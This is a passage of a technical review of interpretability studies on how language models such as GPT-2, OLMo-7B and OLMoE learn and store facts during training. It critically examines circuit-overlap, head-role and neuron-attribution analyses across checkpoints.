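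A model's circuits can change when it is trained on new facts. After GPT-2 Small had finished training on one set of new people, Ou and colleagues trained it on a second set, and more than 60% of the edges in its circuit changed. Two random circuits of this size would differ in about 75% of their edges. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new training data reduced forgetting of the old facts.

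### Did the deeper layers change first?

Ou and colleagues describe the order as deep-to-shallow, with the middle and deeper layers first developing attribute extraction and the lower layers then enriching the subjects. Much of their evidence concerns attention heads, which they sorted by Chughtai and colleagues' method. Mover heads, which Chughtai and colleagues call subject heads, draw mainly on the subject's tokens, while relation heads draw mainly on the relation's tokens.

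During the formation phase in the two GPT-2 models, the proportion of mover heads rose from almost zero and the proportion of relation heads fell, mostly in the middle and deeper layers. The circuits also lost edges that start in the lower layers and gained edges that start higher up. All these proportions levelled off after the bend.

The rise of mover heads has another possible explanation. Chughtai and colleagues' method measures a head's effect as its contribution to the logit of the correct answer. Before training, the model contains no information about where Liora Shane Driscoll lives, so even a head that copies everything from her name to the final position can't raise the correct city's logit. It can count as a mover head only once the layers below it add useful information to her name's hidden state, so a head could change category without any change in its own weights. Lv and colleagues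 found two suitable heads in the original GPT-2 Small, which carry a country's name to the final position.

The evidence for the second half of the claim is even less direct. Ou and colleagues infer the later enrichment from three observations: the wiring was stable, performance kept rising, and the correct attribute became readable in the middle and later layers before the final one ("early decoding"). The first two show that the weights within the circuit improved, but not in which layers. They measured early decoding at the prompt's last token, where a better-enriched subject and a better extraction head would produce the same result. Nobody looked at the subject's last token, where enrichment happens. A fairly simple test would be to count the correct attributes there at each checkpoint, as Geva and colleagues did in finished models.

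A comparison by frequency gives the claim some indirect support. Circuits identified using people who appeared only once worked about as well on frequently mentioned people as those people's own circuits did. Circuits identified using frequently mentioned people did poorly on people who appeared once. The connections are evidently adequate in both cases, so the rare people's facts must be missing from the information those connections carry. This fits a model that forms the connections first and adds the facts later, but it still doesn't show which layers add them.

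### Where the new facts go

Two studies changed the weights of finetuned models to test where new facts are stored. Neither tracked the order in which layers learned, but both show how much Ou and colleagues assumed in their inference.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, finetuned four models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together. They then ran each original model but switched to the finetuned weights at chosen token positions. If the finetuned weights process only the first actor's name, any new information must enter there, through enrichment. If they process only the last token of the prompt, the original weights, which lack the new fact, have processed the name, so the model must look the fact up at the last token.

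Using the finetuned weights at both places recovered nearly all of the finetuned model's performance, and using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases one place was enough. The lookup at the last token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. This lookup depended on the MLP layers and the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the network.

New facts can therefore go into late layers, and a model can improve after its wiring has settled even if the subject isn't enriched any further. Late enrichment is still plausible for the GPT-2 models, where the evidence on heads comes from. It's a riskier assumption for TinyLlama, which has the same architecture as Llama 2.

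Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, found that the layer where a fact is stored also affects what a model can infer from it. They finetuned OLMo-7B on 20 facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and tested it on questions that depended on them, such as which language people in John Doe's city speak. The new fact is the first of two reasoning steps in these questions. In a second dataset, it was the second step. The model learned who the mayor of Tokyo was and had to name the mayor of the city with a certain temple.

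They repeated the finetuning with some layers frozen. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer among 20 options, where 0 is perfect and 9.5 is chance.

| Layers frozen | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All 32 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts themselves perfectly in the first three conditions. Either the early or the late layers can store them, but a fact stored in the late layers is retrieved too late to be the first step of an inference, and a fact stored in the early layers is of little use as the second step.

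When no layers were frozen, the early and middle layers stored more of the new facts than the later layers did. Resetting the first 24 layers after finetuning worsened the average rank of the "lives in" facts from 0 to 5.10, while resetting the last 8 had no effect. So there is direct evidence that the lower layers of OLMo-7B store new facts, but no direct evidence that they do so after the upper layers have adapted.

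### A similar order, and an apparent exception

Ou and colleagues' results resemble those from models trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. In the biography models, recall stayed near zero until attention from the predicting position had shifted to the names. In GPT-2 Small, recall through each fixed set of edges stayed flat until the circuit's connections had mostly stopped changing. In both cases, the mechanism for extracting facts formed before the model learned most of the facts.

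The evidence from models trained from scratch is stronger, because Zucchet and colleagues removed the plateau by giving a new model attention patterns from one that had trained longer. Ou and colleagues have evidence only from timing. Their formation phase is also probably a different process. GPT-2 could already extract attributes, so training during those epochs may have adapted its existing heads to three-part names and the style of the biographies.

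Feng and colleagues' main experiment seems to show the reverse order, in which a model learns facts before it learns to use them. They call the components that query and process a stored fact "extractive structures", and propose that these form when a model is trained on the implications of a fact it has already stored. The model could either memorise the implication separately or learn to derive it from the stored fact, and the second solution will also work for later facts.

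To test this, Feng and colleagues invented a rule that paired each city with an animal, so "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied that John Doe had a second made-up relation to the tiger. They continued pretraining OLMo-7B on the facts and implications for 80 people in one of three orders: facts first, implications first, or mixed. Each model was trained on every sentence eight times and learned both the facts and the implications. They then finetuned each model on only the facts about 20 other people and tested it on the implications. The models trained on facts first or on the mixture generalised much better than the model trained on implications first. The implications-first model still improved slightly, which the proposal doesn't explain.

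A second test used the checkpoints in the middle and at the end of the facts-first run. The model had learned the facts by the first checkpoint and the implications by the second, so the difference between the two sets of weights should contain the extractive structures. Feng and colleagues added this difference to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the implications of those cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, they added the weight change from training on the implications alone, which gave an average rank of 8.38. The weight difference therefore encoded a step from cities to animals that worked on facts the copy had stored separately. It also encoded some memorised implications, because the average rank of the original implications improved from 8.55 to 3.30.

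The effects depended on the learning rate and were weaker in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2. There are also facts that a model can recall but can't use in this way. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support inferences beyond their own recall, from inert ones, which don't. Whether a fact was linearly readable before finetuning predicted whether it was active better than how well the model recalled it.

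These results conflict less with the plateau experiments than they seem to. Training can improve extraction only after the model has stored some facts, as in the toy model of sparse attention. The model first stores a few facts, then develops a way to extract them, and then stores most of the rest. Feng and colleagues studied the second stage for a two-step inference, and Ou and colleagues mostly studied the third for simple recall.

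### Learned, but only in one kind of sentence

A model may also learn a fact but be able to recall it only from certain prompts. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning a fact from learning to retrieve it by training Pythia-410M in two stages. The first stage trained one copy of the model on 1,000 invented capitals written only as statements ("The capital of A is B.") and another copy on the same capitals written in five forms, including a command ("Name the capital of A: B.") and a short label with its value ("Capital of A: B."). The second stage trained both copies on the same 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements, so any later difference in recalling the new capitals must come from the first stage.

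The table shows how often each model produced the correct new capital, averaged over eight training runs.

| Prompt | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both models had learned the facts about equally well by every measure. The first model still scored zero on the list form with the dash after training for four times as long. The facts in the first stage didn't have to be correct. When that stage paired every country with another country's capital, the later model still averaged 68% on the second and third prompts.

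The design is sound, but the training transferred less broadly than one might conclude from the best results. Neither model saw the second and third prompts in training, but each of those prompts matches one of the five trained forms except in its opening words. The improvement was modest on the last two prompts, which share no pair of adjacent tokens with any trained form. The second model mostly learned to retrieve a capital after "of X:", rather than after any request for one.

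Jang and colleagues then ran the failing list prompt in the statement-only model, but replaced the last token's hidden state at layer 4 with the one from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3%. A state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), so the replacement didn't simply supply the answer. A random state had no effect, and the reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the statement form from 99.7% to 2.3%.

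Part of this result is unsurprising, because patching before the first layer only replaces the colon with the word "is", and rewriting the prompt that way gives 94.8% without any patching. At layer 4, even a state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4%. By layer 6 that state restored only 1.8%, while states from prompts that named a country still restored 70% or more, so the state must by then hold more than the identity of the last word.

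In the more important experiment, Jang and colleagues shifted the model's layer-4 state towards the states that other request forms produce while it trained on the new capitals, again written only as statements. They then tested the model without the shift. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to construct the shift, was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after training without a shift and 10.0% after training with a random one. The model's internal state while it learns a fact therefore helps determine which prompts can retrieve it later.

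In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li reported a related failure in models trained from scratch. One model predicted the first token of the attributes in its training biographies with over 99% accuracy. But even after finetuning on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost none about the other half. Models trained on more varied biographies answered more of these questions.

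When a study follows facts over checkpoints with one prompt per relation, as Ou and colleagues did with "lives in the city of", a rise in accuracy can mean that the model has learned the fact or that it has learned to respond to that wording. Broader training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Qwen2.5-1.5B is a more capable model, and its statement-only version already reached 60.3% on the list form.

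### Why continued pretraining is an imperfect stand-in

The main difficulty with adding facts to a finished model is that it already has attention heads that move subject information and MLP layers full of other facts. These experiments therefore mostly show how existing parts adapt, and can't show which parts form first in a network that has none. The choice of starting checkpoint may also matter. Feng and colleagues used an OLMo checkpoint from just before the final decay of its learning rate, because they worried that the decay would interfere with finetuning.

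The data also differ from pretraining data. Ou and colleagues used only biographies, each with the same five kinds of fact. Even a person mentioned once in the corpus appeared 25 times during GPT-2 Small's training, which totaled about 250 million tokens. In pretraining, a rare fact may appear only a handful of times across trillions of tokens. Such uniform, repeated data are usual in these experiments. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a corpus of 3,075 facts that yields 92,250 short training texts, repeated for ten epochs.

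Different experimental choices can also produce quite different results. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, continued training Llama-3.2-1B on about 9,000 updated Wikipedia articles and used the same EAP-IG method to find its circuits. Overlap with the original model's circuit dropped sharply after one epoch and kept falling, while the circuits' performance fluctuated. They conclude that training keeps changing the circuits used for recall instead of consolidating them.

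This conflicts with Ou and colleagues less than it seems to, because a circuit can move away from its starting point and towards its final form at the same time. The experiment is also a poor test of consolidation. Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains small additions to chosen weight matrices, and applied it only to the query and value matrices of attention. The MLP layers couldn't change, so the new facts had to be stored elsewhere. The circuits came from a single prompt about the heads of state of 16 countries, and three of the people listed as correct answers (Donald Trump, Karol Nawrocki and Catherine Connolly) took office after the researchers had downloaded the articles on 2 January 2025. Although the circuits for that prompt changed a great deal, the same model's average score on a broader set of questions about the new material rose from 30% to 40% by epoch 4 and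 was still 40% at epoch 10.

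## Attention heads and MLP layers across public checkpoints

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked every attention head and MLP layer of OLMo-7B through its original pretraining. They used the April 2024 version, which has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 1,024 heads. They studied 40 checkpoints, spaced about 21 billion tokens apart from 20 billion to 838 billion tokens, and also the final model, which they put at about 2.7 trillion tokens.

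### Which facts came first

The test set has 160 facts from ten relations, with 12 to 20 facts and one prompt per relation. In three relations (47 facts), the answer is the name of a book's author, a film's director or a company's chief executive. Hakimi and colleagues call the other seven relations location-based, although these include official languages and athletes' sports.

The model ranked the correct first token at the top for 80% of location facts by the fifth checkpoint (104 billion tokens). It did not reach 80% for name facts until the fourteenth (293 billion). The right name was usually among the top ten candidates by about the thirteenth checkpoint, so the remaining problem was mostly ranking it first. Official languages were the easiest, with all the correct answers already in the top ten at the first checkpoint, so the series starts too late to show how the model first learned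 them.

The simplest explanation for the difference may be word frequency. Hakimi and colleagues counted words in a large text corpus and found that the subjects and answers of the location facts appear about 92,000 times each on average, and those of the name facts about 2,000 times. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the task, since there are many more prominent people than prominent places to choose from, but it's hard to say that complexity had any effect when the frequencies differ 46-fold.

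They also used the final model to select the facts, keeping only those it answered correctly with a probability above 75%. This guarantees a final accuracy of 100% and excludes any fact that the model learned early and later lost.

### Information flow routes

Activation patching would have been too expensive for 40 checkpoints of a model this size. Hakimi and colleagues instead used a method that Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, had developed, which needs only one ordinary run of the model per text. It works backwards from a prediction:

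1. Run the model on the sentence and store the hidden states and the outputs of all components.
2. Start with the last hidden state at the position that predicts the token of interest.
3. Write this state as the sum of the vectors that produced it. For an MLP layer, these are the previous state and the layer's output. For an attention layer, they are the previous state and one vector for each combination of head and source position.
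4. Give each vector a share of the importance, depending on how close it is to the sum.
5. Keep the vectors whose share is above a threshold, and move down to the hidden states they came from.
6. Repeat until reaching the input tokens.

The connections that remain are the route. A head is on the route if at least one of its vectors survived. The shares in step 4 come from

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

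importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / Σ proximity(zₖ, y)

where y is the sum, z is one of the vectors in it, and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the vectors (3, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 0) add up to (4, 2), whose length by this measure is 6. Their distances from the sum are 2, 3 and 7, so their proximities are 4, 3 and 0, and their shares are 57%, 43% and nothing.

The method gives the third vector no credit because it points away from the sum, even though it changed the result. For the same reason, the method might miss a head that works by lowering the score of a wrong answer.

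The score also doesn't depend on the correct answer. It measures each component's local contribution to a hidden state. In GPT-2 small, Ferrando and Voita found that routes for a well-studied naming task consisted largely of heads that patching had already identified, plus several that were active on almost every prompt. Comparing the results with those for similar prompts that didn't require the task removed these extra heads. *The Same But Different* (2024) likewise notes that the method tends to find larger circuits and more generic components than path patching, a form of activation patching that tests individual connections.

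In Ferrando and Voita's test, the method processed 50 examples in 5 seconds, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes. Patching results can also depend on the choice of contrasting prompts, which this method doesn't need. Hakimi and colleagues could not use the method on Pythia because Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel instead of one after the other.

### From routes to roles

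For each token in the test sentences, Hakimi and colleagues recorded which components were on the route to its prediction. A component's activity score is the share of tokens for which it was on the route. They computed this score over four sets of tokens, each of which defines a role.

| Role | Tokens counted | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| General | the whole sentence, except the final full stop | all facts |
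| Entity | the subject and the answer | all facts |
| Relation-answer | the answer | the facts of one relation |
| Fact-answer (also "answer-specific") | the answer | a single fact |

A head has a role if its score is above 0.1. If it qualifies for several, it gets the one highest in the table, and if it qualifies for none, it is inactive.

The role names can be misleading. A head counts as "general" if it is on the route for more than 10% of the tokens in short factual sentences, even if it doesn't work on other kinds of text. In "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", the answer is one word out of seven, so a head that only helped predict the answer in every sentence like this one would score 0.14 and count as general. In longer sentences, it would fall below the threshold but still qualify as an entity head. An attention head that extracts attributes for all ten relations, which most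 people would want to call a recall head, therefore can't appear in either of the two answer categories.

At the other end of the table, gaining or losing one route can change a head's role. In a relation with 17 facts whose answers are single tokens, a head on the route for one answer is a fact-answer head. If it joins the route for a second answer, its relation score is 2/17, or 0.12, and it becomes a relation-answer head. If it drops out of its only route, it becomes inactive.

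### More heads in every role

The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, or from 11% to 41% of the total. The last column of the table gives the share of heads that kept their role from one checkpoint to the next.

| Role | Heads at 20B tokens | Heads in the final model | Kept role at next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Entity | 0 | 13 | 45% |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 | 72% |
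| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| Inactive | 911 | 601 | 96% |

The final counts for relation-answer and fact-answer heads may be swapped. Hakimi and colleagues also published how many heads moved between each pair of roles. Adding up these moves gives exactly the published totals for general and entity heads, but the sums for the other two roles are much closer to the published counts if there are 99 relation-answer heads and 78 fact-answer heads. None of the arguments below depends on which is correct.

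Hakimi and colleagues describe the development as hierarchical, with the model relying first on general heads and specialised ones appearing later. This is right in terms of proportions, since general heads fell from 83% of active heads to 55%, but the general group also gained the most members, 139 in all. The specialised heads did not mainly develop out of general ones. Over the whole series, heads moved from the relation-answer role to the general role 338 times and in the opposite direction 234 times, and most new fact-answer heads had been inactive at the previous checkpoint.

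The count that rose from 113 to 423 includes heads that help predict any word in the sentence, such as "city" after "capital". The 160 facts were also not compared with sentences that require no recall, so the rise doesn't show that the recall circuit grew.

Heads in the early and late layers switched roles often, while those in layers 10 to 18 were comparatively steady. The steadiness was clearest for location facts. For name facts, more heads in these layers were active, and they switched more often between the relation-answer and fact-answer roles. Hakimi and colleagues counted switches without dividing by the number of active heads, so a layer with few active heads would also look steady. The steadiness therefore may not mean that the core of the recall mechanism settles early, although subject enrichment and the first part of attribute extraction happen at around this depth in other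 models.

### Overlap in a growing set

Hakimi and colleagues measured stability by calculating the Jaccard overlap between the heads that had a given role at each checkpoint and those that had it in the final model. They report on their conference poster that the overlap for general heads rises from about 0.3 to about 0.8.

An overlap of 0.3 looks like heavy turnover, but two sets of such different sizes can't overlap much. Even if all 94 of the original general heads had still been general at the end, the intersection would contain 94 heads and the union 233, and the overlap would be

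94 / 233 = 0.40

The measured value is therefore about three quarters of the maximum. An overlap of 0.3 between sets of 94 and 233 heads means they share about 75, so roughly 80% of the first checkpoint's general heads were also general in the final model. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 21. The overlap greatly understates how stable the general heads were, and most of the later rise in overlap is due to the growth of the set.

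The same ceiling is far lower for the specialised roles. Eight relation-answer heads can't have an overlap of more than 0.10 with a final set of 78, and for fact-answer heads the limit is 0.11. Early values near zero for these roles are therefore almost no evidence of whether the original heads kept their function. Reporting both the overlap and the share of early heads that survive would have avoided the problem.

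### The long gap before the final model

Fact-answer heads had the highest turnover. Hakimi and colleagues report that the overlap in these heads was only 0.2 even between the final model and the checkpoint just before it.

"Just before" is misleading here. The last checkpoint they examined is at 838 billion tokens, and on their figures the final model came about 1.9 trillion tokens later. The Allen Institute's *Model Card for OLMo 7B April 2024* (2024) lists 2.05 trillion training tokens, which would shorten the gap to about 1.2 trillion. Either way, more than half of the training took place between that checkpoint and the final model. For the last 50 billion tokens, the Allen Institute also switched to a higher-quality mixture that included all its available Wikipedia text, and lowered the learning rate to zero. After this much training and these changes, an overlap of 0.2 can't show that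 heads were still changing quickly at the end of training.

The evidence for rapid change is stronger earlier in the series, where only 48% of fact-answer heads kept their role from one checkpoint to the next, 21 billion tokens later.

About half of the fact-answer heads kept that role from one checkpoint to the next. Over a gap 60 to 90 times as long, the overlap was 0.2, which means that about a third of the heads had the role at both ends, if the two sets were of similar size. If the model had permanently replaced half of these heads in every interval, the overlap would have fallen to the chance level of about 0.05 within a few checkpoints. The higher overlap suggests that many of the same heads kept losing the role and regaining it.

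This turnover is expected given how the role is defined. If a head's importance is close to the threshold, a tiny change in its weights can add it to or remove it from the route for a single answer, which changes its label. Some of the turnover is therefore likely to be heads moving back and forth across the threshold, and repeated measurements would be needed to tell how much. The 0.2 overlap is still fairly low, so there was probably some lasting change in these heads as well.

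### Are the MLP layers stable?

Hakimi and colleagues interpret the MLP layers as a "steady processing backbone", in contrast to the changeable attention heads. In the abstract on the publisher's website, they go further and describe these layers as "continually refining stored knowledge". The study can't support this second claim, because it recorded whether each MLP layer was on the route but did not examine what the layer stored.

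The first claim has problems too. There are only 32 MLP layers, and the method treats each one, with its thousands of neurons, as a single unit, while it splits attention into 32 heads per layer. Ferrando and Voita explain that an undivided MLP layer naturally gets a higher importance score than a single head. All 32 MLP layers were active throughout, and Hakimi and colleagues raised the threshold for assigning their roles from 0.1 to 0.9. With this threshold, the layers only ever had two roles, general and relation-answer. Heads could also be inactive, and much of their switching was into or out of that state.

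Hakimi and colleagues' appendix has figures that allow a fairer comparison of heads and MLP layers. From one checkpoint to the next, general MLP layers kept their role 93% of the time and general heads 95%. Relation-answer MLP layers kept theirs 87% of the time, compared with 72% for relation-answer heads. Between the last checkpoint and the final model, 13 of the 32 MLP layers (41%) changed role, as did 19% of all heads and about 31% of the heads that had been active at that checkpoint.

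The appendix text also states that MLP layers hardly switch in the upper half of the network, but the per-layer counts on the same page show dozens of switches there.

A change of role doesn't mean that an MLP layer is unstable. With a threshold of 0.9, a layer can change role by going from 91% of the tokens to 89%, which hardly matters for recall. The data don't show a difference in stability between attention and MLP layers. To find one, researchers would have to divide the MLP layers into smaller parts. Other researchers have since tracked individual neurons in the same model family.

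Hakimi and colleagues warn that the high threshold may exaggerate how general the MLP layers are, and that larger units are more likely to look general. They also report that moderate changes to the threshold for heads did not alter the overall trends. Other limitations they list are the gaps between checkpoints, the small set of English facts, and the lack of a causal check on the routes, because patching would have taken too much compute. The missing causal check is probably the most serious limitation, since the study does not show that switching off a fact-answer head would make the model forget a fact.

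### A head that begins to matter late

Roles and overlaps also can't show whether a component helps or hurts. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested this directly by replacing head outputs at different points in training.

The main task is the same as Ferrando and Voita's. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters all preferred the wrong name for a period early in training. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly on only 31.7% of the prompts, although its loss on ordinary text was still falling. The nine extra PolyPythias runs at that size all had a similar dip in accuracy.

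Dahiya and Blondin found a set of heads in each model that copied the repeated name to the final position. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the model's output shifted towards the correct answer. They then identified the head that most lowered the repeated name's score in the finished model and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. In the smallest model, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000, and 93% at the end of training.

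They also copied the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. This closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final preferences, depending on model size. Like the experiment with borrowed attention patterns in the biography models, it shows that a part that develops later accounts for at least a good deal of what the early model lacked.

In an appendix, Dahiya and Blondin applied part of this analysis to facts. Each prompt gives the capital of one country, then the capital of another, and the model must then repeat the first. The score is the logit of the correct capital minus that of the other. They don't name the model there, but the training steps match Pythia's checkpoints.

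| Training step | Correct choices | Change in score when the late head is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 56.7% | not given |
| 2,000 | not given | −0.029 |
| 3,000 | 8.3% | +0.044 |
| Final | 91.7% | −1.330 |

The head in the last column lowers the competing capital's score in the finished model. Replacing it made almost no difference at steps 2,000 and 3,000, when the model was still failing. At the end of training, replacing it reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by about two thirds, from 1.970 to 0.640.

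This is a small test, and its results should be read with care. Dahiya and Blondin chose the head because it mattered at the end of training, so it was likely to look weaker at earlier checkpoints, when another head could have done the same job. They report no error ranges for these effects, and they did not repeat the copying-head experiments with facts.

The other reason is that the prompt already contains the answer. The model can succeed by finding the earlier sentence about the same country and copying the capital from it, without retrieving anything from its weights. The test measures how the model chooses between two candidates. That choice may resemble the final stage of recall, but it does not involve subject enrichment.

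Even so, the result shows a problem with studies that track which heads are important. The heads that copied the wrong name had a large effect on the output, so a measure that ignores whether an effect is helpful could count them as part of the mechanism for the task. Dahiya and Blondin found a related reversal in OLMo-1B, where disrupting the hidden state at the repeated name slightly improved the model's preference for the correct name early in training and badly damaged it at the end. Pythia's dip was at its deepest by step 3,000, or about 6 billion tokens. If OLMo-7B went through a similar phase at a similar point, it was over before the first of the 40 checkpoints that Hakimi and colleagues examined, which is at 20 billion tokens.

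## Neurons that matter for facts in a dense and a mixture-of-experts model

Hakimi and colleagues treated each MLP layer of OLMo-7B as a single unit, so they could not tell whether the neurons inside a layer stayed the same. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored each neuron separately and compared the dense model OLMo-7B with the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B. They followed OLMo for 600,000 training steps (about 2.5 trillion tokens) and OLMoE for 1.2 million (about 5 trillion tokens).

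Wang and colleagues' test set has 906 subject–answer pairs from 12 relations, with prompts such as "The capital of France is the city of". They classify only two relations, capitals and languages of countries, as factual. The others include antonyms, the first and last letters of words, the colour inside a fruit, and the religion or gender that the model associates with a name or an occupation. They report overlaps only across all 12 relations combined, so their results describe short-answer prompts in general more than world facts. They measure performance by HIT@10, the share of prompts for which the correct answer is among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

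### Scoring one neuron

The score comes from Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. It is the rise in the log-probability of the answer when a neuron's output is added to the hidden state:

I = ln p(w | x + m·v) − ln p(w | x)

Here w is the answer, x is the hidden state before the addition, m is the neuron's activation and v is the neuron's fixed output vector. The probabilities come from applying the model's final matrix to the hidden state, even in middle layers, an approximation that Geva and colleagues also used.

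Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words. Suppose x gives them logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first word has a probability of 3%. A neuron that adds 3 to the first logit and 1 to each of the others raises that probability to 20%, which gives the neuron a score of about 1.8. If the neuron's output doubles, so that it adds 6 to the first logit and 2 to each of the others, the probability rises to 64% and the score to 3.0.

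In a mixture-of-experts model, the router also gives each chosen expert a weight, called the gate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, put the gate g inside the score:

I = ln p(w | x + g·m·v) − ln p(w | x)

With a gate of 0.5, the stronger neuron in the example would add 3 and 1, and its score would fall from 3.0 to 1.8. A neuron in an expert that the router did not select adds nothing, so it scores zero on that prompt.

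Wang and colleagues score attention in the same way. Each head in these models reads 128 numbers from the positions it attends to and writes a fixed vector for each number. They call each number, together with its vector, an attention neuron.

The score finds neurons that matter for recall. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons in Llama-7B, out of about 352,000, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 21.5% to 9.2%. Zeroing neurons chosen by any of the seven other scores they tested had a smaller effect. But the highest-scoring neurons were all in layers 17 to 31 of the 32-layer model. Earlier neurons that activate these late ones add little to the answer directly, so the score largely misses them. The comparison of OLMo and OLMoE therefore covers the last steps of recall and shows little about subject enrichment.

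### The top 1% at successive checkpoints

At each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the largest absolute scores and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the sets from successive checkpoints. The MLP sets contain about 3,500 of OLMo's 352,000 neurons and about 10,500 of OLMoE's 1.05 million. The last column converts each overlap into the fraction of one set that is also in the other.

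| Neurons | Model | Step | Overlap | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | OLMo | 70,000 (peak) | 10.2% | 19% |
| MLP | OLMo | 600,000 | 4.9% | 9% |
| MLP | OLMoE | 70,000 | 27% | 43% |
| MLP | OLMoE | 200,000 | 17.1% | 29% |
| MLP | OLMoE | 1,200,000 | 44.2% | 61% |
| Attention | OLMo | 70,000 (peak) | 24.6% | 39% |
| Attention | OLMo | 600,000 | 15.1% | 26% |
| Attention | OLMoE | 100,000 | 44.9% | 62% |
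| Attention | OLMoE | 200,000 | 33.4% | 50% |
| Attention | OLMoE | 1,200,000 | 57.7% | 73% |

All of these overlaps are far above the 0.5% or so expected between two random sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that OLMoE forms a lasting core of important neurons through stages of exploration, refinement and consolidation, and that OLMo never forms one. Because they rank neurons by absolute score, the important neurons in both models include some that make the correct answer less likely.

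They also compared checkpoints by their importance profiles, meaning how importance was distributed over the layers. Across all pairs of checkpoints up to step 600,000, the MLP profiles had an average correlation of 0.54 in OLMo and 0.97 in OLMoE. For the attention profiles, the averages were 0.49 and 0.97. They conclude from this that OLMoE's profile settles within 100,000 steps.

That may well be true of the profile, but it has only 16 numbers, one per layer, and these can stay constant while the neurons inside each layer change. The OLMo average also includes some very early checkpoints. The mean score of OLMo's MLP layers rose from 0.064 at step 30,000 to 0.270 at the end, so part of the low correlation may come from comparing a profile that was still forming with the final one.

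A second measure divides each layer's variation over training by the size of its mean score. It averages 5.01 for OLMo and 0.37 for OLMoE. The ratio becomes very large when a layer's mean is close to zero, so a few unimportant layers may account for this thirteen-fold difference.

### Wider gaps late in training

The checkpoints appear to be about 10,000 steps apart up to step 70,000 and 100,000 apart from step 100,000 onwards. Neuron sets normally differ more when the checkpoints are further apart. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) found this in another model. OLMoE's dip at step 200,000 is therefore suspicious, because that seems to be the first comparison over a full 100,000 steps. The wider gap alone could have produced the "refine" phase.

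The same change makes OLMo look less stable than it probably was. Its average overlap for MLP neurons was 6.3% between steps 10,000 and 70,000, and 6.1% between steps 100,000 and 600,000. If OLMo had continued to replace neurons at the early rate, a gap ten times as long should have lowered the overlap sharply. The description of continual churn therefore doesn't fit, because either the important neurons changed more slowly later on or a small core lasted while the rest kept changing.

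The rise in OLMoE's overlap from 17.1% to 44.2% is probably real. Spacing can't explain it, since the later gaps don't seem to have become shorter. The learning rate is another possible cause, because Wilam saw turnover slow on a training branch where it decayed, although the data changed there too. But Muennighoff and colleagues lowered OLMoE's learning rate to zero only over the last 100 billion of 5.13 trillion tokens, and step 1.2 million comes right at the start of that stage.

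Comparing 44.2% with 4.9% is still unfair, because OLMoE reached the higher figure after twice as much training as OLMo ever received. The difference is smaller but still large over steps 100,000 to 600,000, which both models completed. The average overlap in that range is 25.3% for OLMoE and 6.1% for OLMo, or shared fractions of about 40% and 11%.

### How much of the overlap comes from routing?

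OLMoE's router could raise the overlap even if there is no core of neurons. A neuron can have a score only if the router selects its expert, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in OLMoE settles early. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) describes another open mixture-of-experts model in which more than 70% of routing choices in most layers matched the final ones by the middle of training.

The important neurons are also concentrated in a few layers. Li and colleagues listed the OLMoE experts that held the most high-scoring neurons for each of several relations. Every expert in their main table is in one of four layers near the top of the network.

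Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the important neurons are in four layers and that the router always chooses the same eight experts in each. The top 1% of OLMoE's neurons, 10,486 of them, would then have to come from

4 × 8 × 1,024 = 32,768

neurons. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of 19%. If OLMo's important neurons were similarly confined to a quarter of its layers, the random overlap would be only 2%.

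Real prompts don't all use the same eight experts, and if sixteen were in use per layer, the overlap expected by chance in OLMoE would fall to 9%. Even so, 0.5% is too low a baseline for a model that leaves most of its neurons unused on every prompt. Routing could explain a good part of the difference between the models up to step 600,000, but not an overlap of 44.2%.

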